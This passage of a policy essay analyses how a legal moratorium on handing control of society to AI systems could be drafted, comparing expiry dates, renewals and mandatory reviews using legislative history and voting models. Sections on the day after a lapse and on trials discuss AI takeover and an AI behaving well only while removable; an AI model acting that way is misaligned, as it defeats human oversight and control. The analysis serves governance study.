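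The essay doesn't explain the computation clock further, but its likely purpose is to bring the next vote forward when progress is fast. If AIs come to do most of the world's research, how much happens in a year will depend on how much computing they do. AI already changes substantially within months, so a 20-year ban could apply for most of its term to systems unlike any its drafters had seen.

Measuring each term in AI computation rather than years might bring the expiry date forward far too much. Suppose the world's AI systems do one unit of computation in the first year of a ban, the amount doubles every year, and each term lasts for 20 units. The first term would end after about 4.3 years, the second about a year later, and the third seven or eight months after that. Legislators would have less and less time to learn anything between renewal votes, which undermines the main reason for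 holding them.

A ban set to expire after a fixed amount of computation would also affect its own end date. If it closed most large computing clusters, computation would slow and the ban might last for a century, while a badly enforced ban would soon expire. Companies that wanted the ban to end sooner could run pointless calculations. Scher and colleagues propose leaving small training runs unmonitored, which would make the total hard to count. The same amount of computation would also allow more progress as training methods improved.

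A calendar date has none of these problems, because everyone knows when it will come and no company can move it. Computation would be more useful as a trigger for an early debate than for expiry.

### How many renewals could a ban survive?

A short term gives legislators more chances to end a ban they no longer need, but also more chances to lose one by mistake. Suppose, for illustration, that each renewal independently succeeds with probability 0.95. The table shows the chance that the ban is still in force after 50 years, counting any renewal due in the fiftieth year.

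| Length of term | Renewals needed | Chance that the ban lasts |
|---|---|---|
| 25 years | 2 | 0.95² ≈ 0.90 |
| 5 years | 10 | 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60 |
| 1 year | 50 | 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.08 |

A ban renewed every year would be as durable as one renewed every 25 years only if each vote succeeded about 99.8 per cent of the time. An international ban could be more fragile still. If ten governments each had to renew it, and each had the same independent 95 per cent chance of doing so, all ten would renew it in a given round only about 60 per cent of the time.

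These figures depend heavily on the unrealistic assumption that the votes are independent. Votes a year apart involve mostly the same legislators, with mostly the same opinions. In an extreme case, there is a 95 per cent chance that the legislature always renews the ban and a 5 per cent chance that it never does. Any single vote still has a 95 per cent chance of success, but the ban also has a 95 per cent chance of lasting 50 years, however short its terms are.

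The illustration also gives a renewal vote the same chance of passing after one year as after 25, although opinion has much longer to shift in 25 years. Suppose instead that support is equally likely to collapse in any year, and that a renewal after 25 years has a 0.95 chance of passing. A renewal after one year then has a chance of about 0.998, and the ban has the same 0.90 chance of lasting 50 years with yearly terms as with 25-year terms. Frequent votes would then add danger only if each vote brought a risk of its own, such as a filibuster, a missed deadline or a bargain over an unrelated bill.

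The chance of success could also fall over time. If AI companies became richer and governments more dependent on their systems, as Kulveit and colleagues fear, the tenth renewal would be harder to win than the first. The figure of 0.95 is only a convenient number, and a real estimate would have to come from the historical record of how often legislatures renew temporary laws.

Finally, the table treats every ending as the same, although a ban that ends because people have good evidence about the successors has served its purpose. The toy calculation in the first section valued waiting at 60*q* − 40*r*, where *q* and *r* were the chances that the ban ends with good and with bad successors. If a ban ends by accident with probability *p*, regardless of the evidence, *q* and *r* both equal *p* and waiting is worth 20*p*. But with the larger loss of 1,000 from bad successors, waiting is worth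 −340*p*, which is about −313 for a ban with yearly terms, since it has a 92 per cent chance of ending within 50 years. So the right length for a term depends partly on how bad the drafters think a mistaken handover would be.

### The day after a lapse

When an ordinary law lapses, legislators can usually repair the damage. Congress has often renewed the American tax credit for research late and backdated the renewal. It didn't backdate one renewal in the 1990s, so companies could never claim the credit for a year of their spending, but they could claim it for later spending. The ban on certain assault weapons expired in 2004, and Congress can still pass it again.

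If control passed to AI systems the day after a moratorium lapsed, however, legislators could re-enact the ban the following week, and even backdate it, but they could enforce it only if those systems allowed them to. Scher and colleagues similarly distinguish disasters that humanity would probably survive, such as wars and large cyberattacks, from the more irreversible danger of AI that could permanently disempower humanity.

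A civilisation could be handed over to AI in a day once the moratorium expired, because the expiry date would be public for years beforehand and people plan around such dates. Taxpayers already shift income and deductions between years to get the most out of an expiring tax break, as Kysar describes. A government that expected the moratorium to lapse could install the AI systems, train the staff and draft the laws in advance, leaving only the final legal act for the first day it was permitted.

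Gersen's case for temporary laws is weaker when the law is a ban on AI succession. Deciding in stages helps because people can correct an early mistake later. Legislators who wrongly renew the moratorium can end it at the next vote, but if they wrongly let it lapse, there may not be another vote in which to restore it.

The classic uses of expiry dates also differ from this one because they end a dangerous power if nobody acts, whereas failing to renew a moratorium on succession would end a protection. The US Constitution limits army funding to two years at a time, and Alexander Hamilton defended the limit because it would force legislators to vote openly on whether to keep an army. The legal scholar Bruce Ackerman has proposed emergency powers that would lapse within two weeks unless Congress extended them, and would then need renewal every two months by increasingly large majorities.

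A closer parallel to the army budget would be an expiry date on any authority people give an AI. A city might let an AI system run its port for two years, after which control would return to human managers unless the council voted otherwise. Inaction would favour human control. This works only while humans can take the port back, so it suits limited trials and would be useless for a full handover.

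### Making a lapse less dangerous

Drafters who still wanted an expiry date could add a grace period. The US Bankruptcy Act of 1800 was to last five years "and from thence to the end of the next session of Congress", so that legislators would have one more session to act. Congress repealed it after three years, before the extra time could matter. A grace period guards well against accidents, such as a war or a terrorist attack that fills the legislature's calendar just before the deadline. If it gave legislators a second, independent attempt with a 0.95 chance of success, the risk of losing a renewal would drop from 1 in 20 to 1 in 400. A ban with yearly terms would then have a 0.88 chance of lasting 50 years instead of 0.08. But a vote that failed because of deadlock would probably fail again, and legislators who knew about the grace period might treat its last day as the real deadline.

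Drafters could instead write a narrower ban that stays in force when the moratorium expires. Without one, an expired law usually gives way to whatever law came before it, which may suit nobody. Kysar gives the example of the American estate tax, which Congress repealed for 2010 only. If opponents had blocked a new bill, estates above $1 million would have become taxable again, even if most members preferred a threshold of $3.5 million. If a moratorium on AI succession expired, there would probably be no earlier law to replace it. Drafters could let restrictions on research and trials expire but keep a short list of acts illegal, such as giving an AI command of an army with no human able to overrule it. People could then learn more about possible successors without being allowed to hand power to them.

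This is the most useful of the remedies, but the drafters still have to decide how the fallback ends. Without an expiry date, it could become the permanent human-favouring default, just in a shorter text, and with one, the same danger returns when the fallback expires. A ban on succession is also weak where superintelligence is legal, so the fallback might need to keep the limits on building it, which would leave it not much narrower than the original.

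The last remedy is an automatic short extension. In late 2005, Congress couldn't agree on the future of the USA PATRIOT Act, the counterterrorism law passed after the September 2001 attacks. It voted to extend the expiring provisions for three months, then renewed most of them in March 2006. An automatic rule would extend a moratorium by, say, 90 days whenever legislators failed to decide, without a vote. A single extension would amount to a grace period. But if the extension could repeat indefinitely, the ban would stay in force through inaction, and the people who wanted to end it would again be the ones who had to act.

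A compromise would let the extensions repeat but require a recorded vote during each one, with the moratorium ending only if the vote went against it. Nobody could then end the moratorium by blocking a vote, and legislative leaders couldn't lawfully prolong it by refusing to hold one, though they might refuse anyway. Kysar's central complaint about Congress is that it enforces its own procedures and drops them when they become inconvenient, as it has repeatedly done with its budget rules. A court could punish a missed vote by declaring the moratorium over, but that would bring back the accidental lapse the extensions were meant to prevent. Barring the legislature from other business until it voted would be safer, provided someone outside the legislature could enforce it.

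## Do temporary bans end, or are they renewed out of habit?

Bar-Siman-Tov (2017), in *New Study Explores Relationship Between Temporary (Sunset) Legislation, Better Regulation*, found that most of the temporary laws in a study of the Israeli parliament, the Knesset, had expired. This contradicts the assumption of many legal scholars that legislatures keep extending temporary laws until they are effectively permanent. Temporary laws also rose from 3.49 per cent of all legislation in the first Knesset to 15.41 per cent in the nineteenth.

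Many temporary laws expire simply because the need for them passes, so their expiry is only some comfort to anyone worried about a permanent human-favouring default. Israel's first temporary law, in 1949, let the speaker of the Knesset stand in for the president during a foreign trip. *The political turmoil* (Kotler Hadari, 2020) describes this law and other temporary measures that never seemed to end. The government declared a state of emergency in 1948, and the Knesset has extended it every year since. Ministers spent five years extending a temporary rule that let security guards take their guns home, and campaigners complained that nobody had collected data on its effects. A supreme court judge eventually asked the state's lawyer how long a temporary provision remains temporary.

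A moratorium on AI succession would be closer to these security measures than to the law about the president's trip. When it came up for renewal, its supporters would probably believe that the danger was still there.

### How often legislatures renew

Many American states put expiry dates on public bodies such as licensing boards, typically four to twelve years ahead, and officials usually review a board's work before the legislature decides whether to renew it. *Sunset Legislation in the States* (Baugus and Bose, 2015) counted the results of 505 such reviews in eleven states between 2005 and 2014. The legislatures ended 104 of the boards and laws, or 21 per cent. Ohio accounted for 79 of those, because it reviews many small boards and ad hoc committees. In the other ten states the share was about 11 per cent, and four states ended nothing at all. *Sunsetting Judicial Opinions* (Katyal, 2004)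 cites an older count with similar results, in which states terminated one in five of the agencies they reviewed and modified one in three.

These figures can replace the invented 0.95 chance of renewal in the previous section's illustration. Outside Ohio, the chance of renewal was about 0.89. If the votes were independent, a ban with five-year terms would then have roughly a 0.3 chance of lasting 50 years, instead of 0.60. With Ohio included, the chance would be about 0.1.

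Neither number is strong evidence of what would happen to a ban on succession, because few people outside the trade care whether a state keeps its board of electrologists, who remove hair with an electric current. A ban on succession would have rich opponents and possibly a great deal of public support, and it's hard to guess which would matter more. The reviews do show that legislatures can end things on schedule but usually don't.

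### Why temporary laws are easy to pass and easy to extend

An expiry date may help a bill to pass. *Sunsets Are for Suckers* (Underhill and Ayres, 2022) summarises an analysis of 1,025 randomly chosen bills from the US Congress of 2007 to 2009. About 31 per cent had some time limit, and 13 per cent of the bills with expiry dates became law, compared with 5 per cent of permanent bills.

That gap could mislead, because sponsors may add an expiry date when a bill is in trouble. Fagan and Bilgel (2015), who did the analysis in *Sunsets and federal lawmaking*, adjusted for this using the number of children each legislator had, which they assumed made legislators more likely to use expiry dates without otherwise affecting their bills. They then estimate that an expiry date raises the chance of passage by 60 per cent on average, and by about 20 per cent for bills that already had one. The adjustment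 is unreliable, since members with larger families may also be older and more influential. But Bar-Siman-Tov and Harari-Heit (2019), in *The Legisprudential and Political Functions of Temporary Legislation*, report a similar pattern in Israel, where government bills with expiry dates pass significantly more often than government bills in general.

How a temporary law passes can affect whether it is renewed. If an expiry date wins over the last few doubters, the law passes with a thin majority, and those doubters can vote against renewing it.

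Underhill and Ayres tested whether expiry dates increase support for a law. In late 2019 they showed each of 1,639 American adults one proposed law, either on drug overdoses or on Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people with low incomes. The law was liberal, conservative or neutral. It had no expiry date, expired after five years unless Congress renewed it, or expired after five years unless the federal health department certified that it had worked.

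In Underhill and Ayres's experiment, expiry dates made no significant difference to support overall. They raised support for the conservative laws, mainly among liberals, but did not raise conservatives' support for the liberal ones. Underhill and Ayres call this a "sucker" effect, because only one side compromises. They warn that their tests on subgroups may have been too small to be reliable, and that online volunteers may not reason like legislators. So drafters shouldn't count on an expiry date to win votes for a moratorium. People who saw an expiry date were also less likely to expect Congress to keep a law that had failed.

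People may be more willing to extend a temporary measure than to introduce it. *The slippery slope of rights-restricting temporary measures* (Motsenok, Steiner and colleagues, 2020) describes a 2016 experiment that asked 1,206 Jewish Israelis about a policy that would let interrogators use physical measures on Jewish citizens in terrorism cases. Of those who read that the policy was new, 59.2 per cent approved it. Of those who read that it was already in force and about to expire, 74.8 per cent approved an extension. Whether the policy had supposedly run for six months or five years made no significant difference, so most of the effect seems to come from the first enactment.

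Nobody in the experiment learned whether the policy had worked. Motsenok and colleagues attribute the gap to status quo bias, the tendency to prefer whatever already exists. They concede that some people may have taken the proposal to extend the policy as a sign that it was effective, which would be a weak reason to extend it.

Most Israeli temporary laws expire, even though people surveyed readily approve extensions. This is probably because every survey respondent is asked about an extension, whereas a legislature votes on one only when somebody has the time and motive to propose it. Habit helps a law once it reaches a vote. Bar-Siman-Tov, in an interview with Kotler Hadari, describes a legislator reasoning at that point that the law has already passed once, so it's easy to pass it again. A moratorium on AI succession would be too prominent for anyone to forget, so it would nearly always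 reach that vote.

### Two American laws

In the autumn of 2001, Congress gave the government new surveillance powers under the USA PATRIOT Act, many of which were set to expire after about four years. Katyal describes this as a compromise. Bruce Ackerman had called for any emergency law to lapse after two years, while the attorney general wanted no expiry date or perhaps a five-year one. The House majority leader said the expiry dates mattered to many members, who wanted to see how well the powers worked and how responsibly officials used them.

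In 2006, after the three-month extension, Congress made most of the expiring powers permanent. It kept expiry dates on a few contested ones, including a power to demand business records, and went on extending them for years. They lapsed in June 2015, but Congress restored them within days by passing the USA FREEDOM Act, which also ended the bulk collection of telephone records. They lapsed again in March 2020. The House and Senate passed different bills to renew them but never agreed on one.

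Congress kept renewing these powers for nearly two decades, apart from a lapse of a few days in 2015, but it failed to renew them in 2020.

The federal ban on certain assault weapons was never renewed. Congress passed it in 1994 for ten years and told the attorney general to study its effect on violent crime and drug trafficking. It lapsed in 2004, and Underhill and Ayres note that later attempts to reinstate it failed.

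The difference probably has less to do with the drafting than with who wanted each law. Security agencies used the surveillance powers and asked to keep them. The weapons ban restricted an industry and its customers, who had good reason to organise against it. A moratorium on succession would also restrict an industry, so in this respect it looks more like the weapons ban. But it would need inspectors, who might over time ask to keep it, as the security agencies did with the PATRIOT Act. *Unintended Legislative Inertia* (Eyal-Cohen, 2021) traces a related process in a large public subsidy, which legislators adopted as a local fix for a temporary problem and which grew until it was extremely difficult to repeal.

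### How a brief pause on AI could become permanent

Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) lists more than a dozen ways a pause on advanced AI could backfire, including that a pause meant to be brief "calcifies into a de facto permaban". The paper is about building superintelligence rather than handing over control to it, and it counts only the interests of people alive today. Many of them will die of ageing and disease if superintelligence never arrives to help find cures.

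Bostrom offers two explanations of how the date for lifting a ban could keep slipping. The first is hyperbolic discounting, or discounting the near future much more steeply than the distant future. His example is a swimmer who resolves to get into cold water but balks at the edge. Lifting a ban on AI would likewise require people to take a frightening step today for later benefits.

People could keep renewing a temporary ban forever, even if they always sincerely plan to lift it the following year. Suppose lifting the ban brings 10 units of fear and disruption at once and 15 units of benefit later, and people count anything in the future at half its value. Lifting it today is worth 0.5 × 15 − 10 = −2.5, so they renew it. Lifting it next year is worth 0.5 × (15 − 10) = 2.5, so they plan to do it then. But when next year comes, lifting it immediately is again worth −2.5, so they renew it again.

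The second explanation works even if everyone is consistent. People who are very old or ill have little to lose by gambling on superintelligence soon, while healthier people would rather wait for it to become safer. If the people in charge are always fairly healthy and not very old, they may always want to wait a few decades, and by then others with the same preference will have replaced them. Suppose each legislator would accept the gamble at about 80, and the average legislator is always about 60. The legislature would then always want to wait about 20 more years.

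This second explanation needs some adjustment for a ban on succession, because people could in principle get new medicines from AI systems that don't govern them. A version of it would still apply, because succession takes power from people, and those who vote on it are always the ones in power at the time. Each generation of leaders could sincerely believe that humans should step aside eventually, but prefer that the next generation do it.

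Bostrom thinks that competition would probably stop this kind of procrastination, since a company or country that kept waiting would fall behind. It becomes more worrying when one actor dominates or when an international body has broad discretion over timing. Bostrom accordingly sees more danger of a permanent ban as a pause covers more of the world:

- A leading company that slows down by itself is the least likely to stop forever, because its pause ends when a competitor catches up. Its lead may be only a few months.
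- A national moratorium could last longer than it should. The danger is smaller if officials adopt it for practical reasons, and greater if it comes out of a mass movement that stigmatises the very idea of superintelligence.
- A tightly enforced international prohibition is the most likely to become permanent, because there would be nowhere left for development to continue.

For the risk of hasty succession, the order is roughly reversed. The company's pause avoids becoming permanent only because it ends when a rival catches up, even if nobody has found out whether the systems are safe. Of the three, only the international prohibition could last until people had that evidence, but it could also last long afterwards.

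Estimates of the chance of a lasting ban are little more than guesses. One forecast from 2023, when GPT-4 was the leading model, gave a 10 to 50 per cent chance that law would hold back the spread of advanced AI for more than ten years, with no fixed end date. Part of the argument was that nobody knew how to prove an AI safe, so a temporary pause that depended on such proof would be renewed by default. Some temporary bans do become lasting ones. Germany's three-month halt at its oldest nuclear plants after the Fukushima accident of 2011 became part of a complete phase-out. But such a wide range mainly means that the outcome was uncertain, and three years of rapid progress have changed both what a ban would have to stop and how many people want one.

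### When renewal is a good thing

In Forethought's *Bootstrapping to Viatopia*, MacAskill hopes that short pauses on frontier AI will be extended. ("Viatopia" is his word for a society on course for a nearly ideal future, whatever that turns out to be.) When the one-month pause ends, the people in charge might reasonably decide that they need another month, and after that they might see the value of several more.

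The same could happen with a constitution for a world with advanced AI. Delegates might write one that lasts only a year, then renegotiate it. MacAskill thinks that deliberation would then take "as long, but only as long, as it needs to", which might be a few months or thousands of years. Each time, the people deciding whether to continue would know much more than anyone does now and have better AI advisers.

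This is an attractive answer to the problem of choosing a term in advance, but it relies on people at each stage wanting to reflect a little more. The same essay describes how the process can go wrong. Suppose the leaders of a world government can secure their power for ten years. In that time they find ways to secure another 20, and then another 40. They couldn't have secured permanent rule at the start, but each term gave them the means to secure the next. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity" and suspects it may already be possible to reach. The leaders can also move from locking in their own positions to locking in particular laws or values.

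If a moratorium has a 5 per cent chance of failing at each renewal, it will almost certainly end at some point. But if the chance is 5 per cent at the first renewal and supporters halve it during each term after that, the moratorium has about a 90 per cent chance of lasting forever. Supporters needn't intend this result. They only have to spend each term building up the inspectorate, discouraging people from studying the question and getting everyone used to the ban.

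### Telling a reasoned renewal from a habitual one

MacAskill's hopeful story and his warning both consist of a series of extensions, so nobody could tell them apart by counting votes. In the hopeful story, the time between votes gives people better reasons for deciding whether to continue, while in the warning, each term makes it harder to stop renewing the ban, whatever the reasons.

Bostrom's simplest model of timing gives one precise account of what a good reason would be. Let *p* be the current chance that launching superintelligence kills everyone, and *r* the rate at which further safety work reduces it. Let *m*₀ be the yearly risk of death now, which Bostrom sets at 1 in 40, and *m*₁ the yearly risk after a successful launch, which he sets at 1 in 1,400. Expected remaining life is longest if people keep waiting for as long as

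*p* > (*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*).

The table shows what this implies for different rates of progress.

| Yearly fall in the risk from launching | Keep waiting while the risk is above |
|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 3 per cent |
| 10 per cent | 19 per cent |
| 1 per cent | 69 per cent |
| None | 97 per cent |

These thresholds are unsuitable for a moratorium on succession because they ignore future generations, and anyone who cares about those would wait at much lower levels of risk. The general pattern is more useful. Waiting is worthwhile when people are learning quickly, even if the remaining danger is small, but another term gains very little when they are learning nothing. A case for renewal therefore needs to explain what people expect to find out before the next vote, as well as why succession is still dangerous.

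By that standard, a legislature could renew a ban after long, thoughtful debate and still be acting from something close to habit, if the ban prevented all the research that could change anyone's mind. A ban on building superintelligence partly prevents such research.

The experiment by Motsenok and colleagues suggests a way to measure habit. Pollsters could give a random sample the same facts, then ask half whether they would extend the moratorium and the other half whether they would adopt it today if it didn't exist. If the first group were much more favourable, the difference would be a rough measure of how much support came from the ban already being in place. It is only rough because some preference for the existing state is sensible when the alternative is irreversible. To separate that caution from habit, pollsters would have to remind both groups that nobody could undo a handover.

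Past renewals offer limited evidence of whether legislators reconsidered a law or extended it out of habit. Changes to the text suggest that somebody reviewed it. In a small and unscientific sample of fifteen state reviews, Baugus and Bose found seven renewals with significant changes or recommendations and five with none. It also matters who extends the law and what they have read. Bar-Siman-Tov told Kotler Hadari that some temporary Israeli laws need only one vote to continue, that the government can extend others by itself, and that Knesset members sometimes see the data only on the morning of the debate. None of this evidence is conclusive, since legislators can amend a law they have no intention of ending, and a ban renewed unchanged may have needed no changes.

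The hardest cases are bans that create their own reason for renewal. Bostrom points out that chips and algorithms may keep improving during a pause, so that lifting it releases several years of progress at once. Ending the ban could then be more dangerous in its tenth year than in its first. A legislature that renewed it in the tenth year and again in the twentieth would be responding to a real danger each time, but it would be following the same pattern as the leaders who secured 10 years, then 20, then 40. Easing the ban in stages would break this pattern, but a legislature that votes only on whether to extend the entire ban may never consider it.

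Sometimes learning will have stopped while the danger is still high and no foreseeable research could reduce it. Under Bostrom's model, the best choice is then never to launch if the risk is extreme enough. A legislature in that position would do better to propose a permanent ban openly and defend it on the merits than to renew a temporary one every five years, because people would then at least have chosen permanent human rule.

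## What can a mandatory review do that an expiry date cannot?

A review clause requires people to reconsider a ban at set times, but the ban stays in force during the review and afterwards unless they vote to change it. If the reviewers finish late or the legislature deadlocks, nobody loses the protection. An expiry date also forces a decision, but only because the ban will end if nobody renews it.

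The drawback of a review is that people can ignore it and nothing happens. A moratorium on AI succession with an empty review would be like the ban that nobody ever lifts in the first section's toy calculation, which was worth 0. With the same 60 per cent chance of good successors, an accidental lapse is worth less than 0 if bad successors would do more than one and a half times as much harm as good ones would do good. Anyone who expects that much harm should prefer the risk of an empty review to the risk of an accidental lapse.

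### Australia's cloning ban

In 2002 the Australian parliament passed two Acts on cloning and embryo research. They banned human cloning and the creation of embryos for any purpose except pregnancy, but let researchers get licences to use surplus embryos from fertility treatment. The Acts required an independent review by 19 December 2005. According to the Progress Educational Trust, the reviewers had to consider developments in technology and community attitudes, and recommend any amendments.

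The Legislation Review Committee (2005), known as the Lockhart Review after the retired judge who chaired it, received over a thousand written submissions and reported on the last permitted day. Its six members made 54 recommendations. They recommended keeping the ban on reproductive cloning, which aims to produce a child, but letting licensed researchers clone embryos for stem cells, as long as nobody implanted them or let them develop for more than 14 days.

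The prime minister, John Howard, announced in June 2006 that the government was "not disposed to make any changes" to the rules on embryo research, and in July the states failed to agree on the main proposals. The main parties then allowed a free vote, and individual senators drafted their own bills (Senate Community Affairs Committee, 2006). One was Kay Patterson, who had taken the original ban through the Senate as health minister and had promised in 2002 that any amendments arising from the review would come before parliament. The House of Representatives passed her bill on 6 December 2006, lifting a four-year ban on cloning embryos for stem cells (Echo Education, *Should the Australian Parliament have approved therapeutic cloning?*, 2007).

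So the review clause guaranteed a report but not a vote. If no senator had taken up the report, Howard's refusal would probably have settled the matter. But the ban stayed in force through a year of argument, and the senators had detailed proposals to work from.

The same legislation contained a sunset clause on a rule that limited research to embryos created before a certain date. The rule was meant to give officials time to set up a licensing system. It expired, and Lockhart's committee saw no reason to replace it. Drafters of a moratorium on succession could likewise put expiry dates on temporary administrative rules and require reviews of the main prohibitions.

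Reviews do not always loosen a law. The Independent Review Committee's *Report of the independent review of the Prohibition of Human Cloning*, which followed in 2011, proposed no change to the law's basic structure and mostly recommended clarifying or keeping existing requirements.

### Asking voters whether to start again

The constitutions of fourteen American states require a regular popular vote on whether to call a convention, which could propose a new constitution. The interval is ten years in five states, sixteen in Michigan and twenty in the other eight. In WCMU's *Michigan voters to decide if it's time for a constitutional convention* (2026), the law professor Justin Long explains that sixteen years was meant to give people enough time to find out whether their system of government worked.

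Voters nearly always refuse to call a convention. concon.info's *Election Results for Constitutional Convention Calls from 1960 to Present* lists 36 votes between 1986 and 2022, none of which led to a convention. The last vote that did was in Rhode Island in 1984. More people voted yes than no in Hawaii in 1996 and in Maryland in 2010, but both legislatures argued that a convention needed a majority of everyone who voted in that election, including those who skipped the convention question.

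Michigan voters rejected a constitutional convention in November 2026, as they had in 1978, 1994 and 2010. Dailey (2026), in *‘Money Out of Politics’ ballot measure passes, constitutional convention fails*, reports that 75.5 per cent of the early count was against a convention when the Associated Press called the result. The question will be on the ballot again in 2042. The opponents included both Planned Parenthood and Right to Life, which are on opposite sides of the abortion debate. According to House (2026), in *Michigan elections*, their coalition spent nearly $3 million. It warned that special interests could use a convention to rewrite the constitution and undo provisions that voters had approved, such as the right to abortion added in 2022.

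Dinan (2022), in *Explaining the Prevalence of State Constitutional Conventions*, describes the same worries across the country. Voters fear what a convention might take up, and organisations fear losing the clauses they like. People who agree on little else therefore unite against a question that puts everything at risk at once.

Lockhart's committee, by contrast, gave parliament specific changes to accept or reject. If a review of a moratorium offered only a choice between keeping the ban and ending it, it would resemble Michigan's question and probably get the same answer, even from people who would have accepted a narrow exemption.

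If voters keep a moratorium after a real debate and could have ended it, human rule continues because they chose it, which is different from a permanent default that favours humans. A long run of refusals to end the moratorium is therefore not necessarily a fault.

### How a review can become empty

Drafters have to decide what must follow a review, how often reviews happen, what evidence they cover and who carries them out. A bad choice on any of these can make the reviews pointless.

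A mandatory review most often becomes meaningless because no one acts on the result. Iowans voted for a constitutional convention in the early 1920s, but, according to concon.info's *Periodic Constitutional Convention Comparative Information*, their legislature refused to pass the law needed to hold one. Oklahoma's constitution requires a vote every twenty years on whether to hold a convention, but the legislature has not held that vote since 1970, even though voters rejected its 1994 proposal to remove the requirement. The review conferences in MIRI's draft treaties are similarly weak because they have no power to change anything.

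One remedy is to let reviewers bypass the legislature. Vermont's first constitution set up a council of censors, which met every seven years and could call a constitutional convention itself. According to Dinan, it called ten conventions between 1786 and 1870. A milder remedy would require legislators to vote on the reviewers' draft bill by a fixed date. But the bill should not become law automatically if they miss the date, because the ban could then end through neglect, as it could under a sunset clause.

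A review every sixteen years may suit a state constitution, but AI changes so quickly that reviewers would be judging a technology their predecessors had never seen. If they met every few months, they would have little new to consider and would probably repeat their last report. Lockhart's committee suggested another review three years after any amended law. A similar interval seems reasonable for a moratorium, with a right to start a review early if something important happens.

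The evidence a review considers can be too narrow. If reviewers may examine only how a law operates, they could report that the inspectors were efficient and the licences were in order without asking whether the ban was still justified. The Australian Acts avoided this by including technology and public attitudes in the review. A review of a moratorium would need to include what people had learned about possible successors.

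Finally, a government can pick reviewers who already agree with it. The Australian minister needed the states' agreement to appoint the committee's members. The government also opposed the committee's main proposal, which suggests that it hadn't chosen them for their loyalty.

In *Securing Political Accountability to Future Generations with Retrospective Accountability*, John would instead choose citizens at random and have experts inform them. Ireland's Citizens' Assembly of 2016 worked roughly this way, and its advice led to a referendum on removing the constitutional ban on abortion. John would also have another assembly, about 30 years later, set the members' pension bonuses according to how well they had served future people. A still later assembly would judge that one, so each would have a reason to think several generations ahead.

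This would give reviewers of a moratorium a reason to look beyond their interest in staying in charge. But John acknowledges that the scheme can reward different policies, depending on what members expect later assemblies to want. If everyone expected a bonus for keeping the ban, every assembly might keep it. Succession adds a worse problem. If the reviewers approved a handover, AI systems might control the pensions 30 years later, and members who foresaw this would have a financial reason to please those systems.

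### Evidence that people can get only by trying

Lockhart's committee had plenty of evidence to review. Scientists had cloned animals, researchers abroad had worked on human embryos, and licensed Australian laboratories had produced new stem cell lines since 2002. If a worldwide moratorium forbade AI systems to exercise any authority, its reviewers would have much less evidence. They could study AI advisers, but not how an AI behaves when its decisions are binding.

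People are also reluctant to approve the trials that would tell them more. In 1991 the economists Raquel Fernandez and Dani Rodrik showed that a majority can reject a reform that a majority would want to keep once they had it. Suppose 100 people vote on a reform, and 40 know they will gain one unit each. Of the other 60, 20 will gain one unit and 40 will lose one, but none of them knows which group they are in. Each of the 60 expects to lose a third of a unit, so the reform fails by 60 votes to 40. If somebody had imposed it, 60 people would have gained and voted to keep it.

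Strulovici (2009), in *Learning While Voting*, studies groups that can try something and then stop. A safe option pays everyone *s*. A risky option pays an average of *g*, which is larger, to people it suits, and nothing to everyone else. People find out whether it suits them only while the group is using it. Someone deciding alone should try the risky option if the chance that it suits them is at least

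μ*s* / (μ*g* + *g* − *s*),

where μ is the rate at which they discount the future, divided by the rate at which good news reaches people the option suits. If *s* is 1, *g* is 2 and μ is 1, they should try it at a chance of one third. On immediate payoffs alone, they would need a chance of one half. They accept worse odds because they might learn something useful.

Learning is worth less to a voter than to someone deciding alone, because the voter may not be able to act on it. People who discover that the risky option doesn't suit them may be stuck with it if the winners become a majority, and people who discover that it does suit them may see the others vote to abandon it. Strulovici calls these the "loser trap" and "winner frustration". In a very large group, each person has so little control over later votes that everyone behaves as if learning had no value, and the required chance goes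 back up to one half. Millions of voters could therefore turn down a trial that each would have chosen if deciding alone.

Strulovici's solution is a voting rule under which the risky option needs more votes to continue as time passes, on a schedule fixed at the start. The threshold rises because few people will have benefited early on, but many should have benefited later if the option is worth keeping. A trial of AI authority under this rule would be fairly easy to start and would end unless support for it grew.

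In *Collective Experimentation*, Freer, Martinelli and Wang (2019) tested a simplified version with 96 students. Groups of three could try a risky project that would pay each member either 500 or 50 tokens, instead of a safe 350. Half the students voted at every stage. The other half had no middle vote, which in theory should have kept them from giving up too early. The table shows how often groups finally adopted the project. Adoption was worthwhile overall only if at least two members had learned that they would gain.

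| Members who learned they would gain | Adopted, with a middle vote | Adopted, without one |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 per cent | 12 per cent |
| One | 22 per cent | 36 per cent |
| Two or three | 75 per cent | 94 per cent |

Groups without the middle vote adopted more good projects but also more bad ones. Freer and colleagues conclude that voting every time worked better overall, because the students were too optimistic and an extra vote gave them another chance to stop. The extra vote would be even more valuable if a wrong decision to adopt were irreversible, as with succession. The experiment is a reason to keep votes in the middle of a trial, although three students playing for a few dollars are a poor model of a legislature.

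In Strulovici's basic model, the only news people get about the risky option is good news. When bad news is also possible, sharing power still weakens the incentive to experiment, but a group that learns from disasters may experiment for too long or too briefly, depending on where it starts. Learning from disasters may be closer to what would happen with AI, since a system with authority over something important could perform well for years before it did serious harm.

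### Trials that could turn into a handover

An exemption for limited, reversible trials would supply some of the missing evidence. If a city council let an AI run its port for two years, as in the earlier example, reviewers could compare accidents, costs and complaints with those at ports that people run.

Reviewers would learn less about final control. An AI may behave well because it knows the council can remove it. To show what it would do otherwise, a trial would have to give it a real opportunity to misbehave, and would then no longer be entirely safe.

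A successful trial can also become hard to reverse. Experienced managers retire or find other work. Those who stay spend their days approving the AI's plans, so they get practice in judging plans but not in making them or carrying them out in an emergency. Their reports may still sound competent long after they can no longer run the port. The better the AI performs, the less likely anyone is to notice this loss of skill, and the harder it is to justify paying a human crew to stand by.

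Many small trials can add up in the same way. A country could take back one port quite easily, but perhaps not 50 ports, the power grid and the tax office in the same month. Once that many trials were running, those who had gained from them might be a majority, as in Strulovici's loser trap, and might vote to continue even if the system had begun to harm everyone else. This would be the gradual loss of control that Kulveit and colleagues describe, even though every step had been licensed.

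Drafters could cap the share of any essential service under trial at one time. They could also require drills in which officials switch the AI off without warning and people run the port for a month. If the people couldn't cope, the trial would have failed, however well the AI had done. These drills would delay ships and cost money, so cities would be tempted to skip them or announce them in advance. An inspector from outside the city should therefore choose the date.

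### Who decides that a condition has been met?

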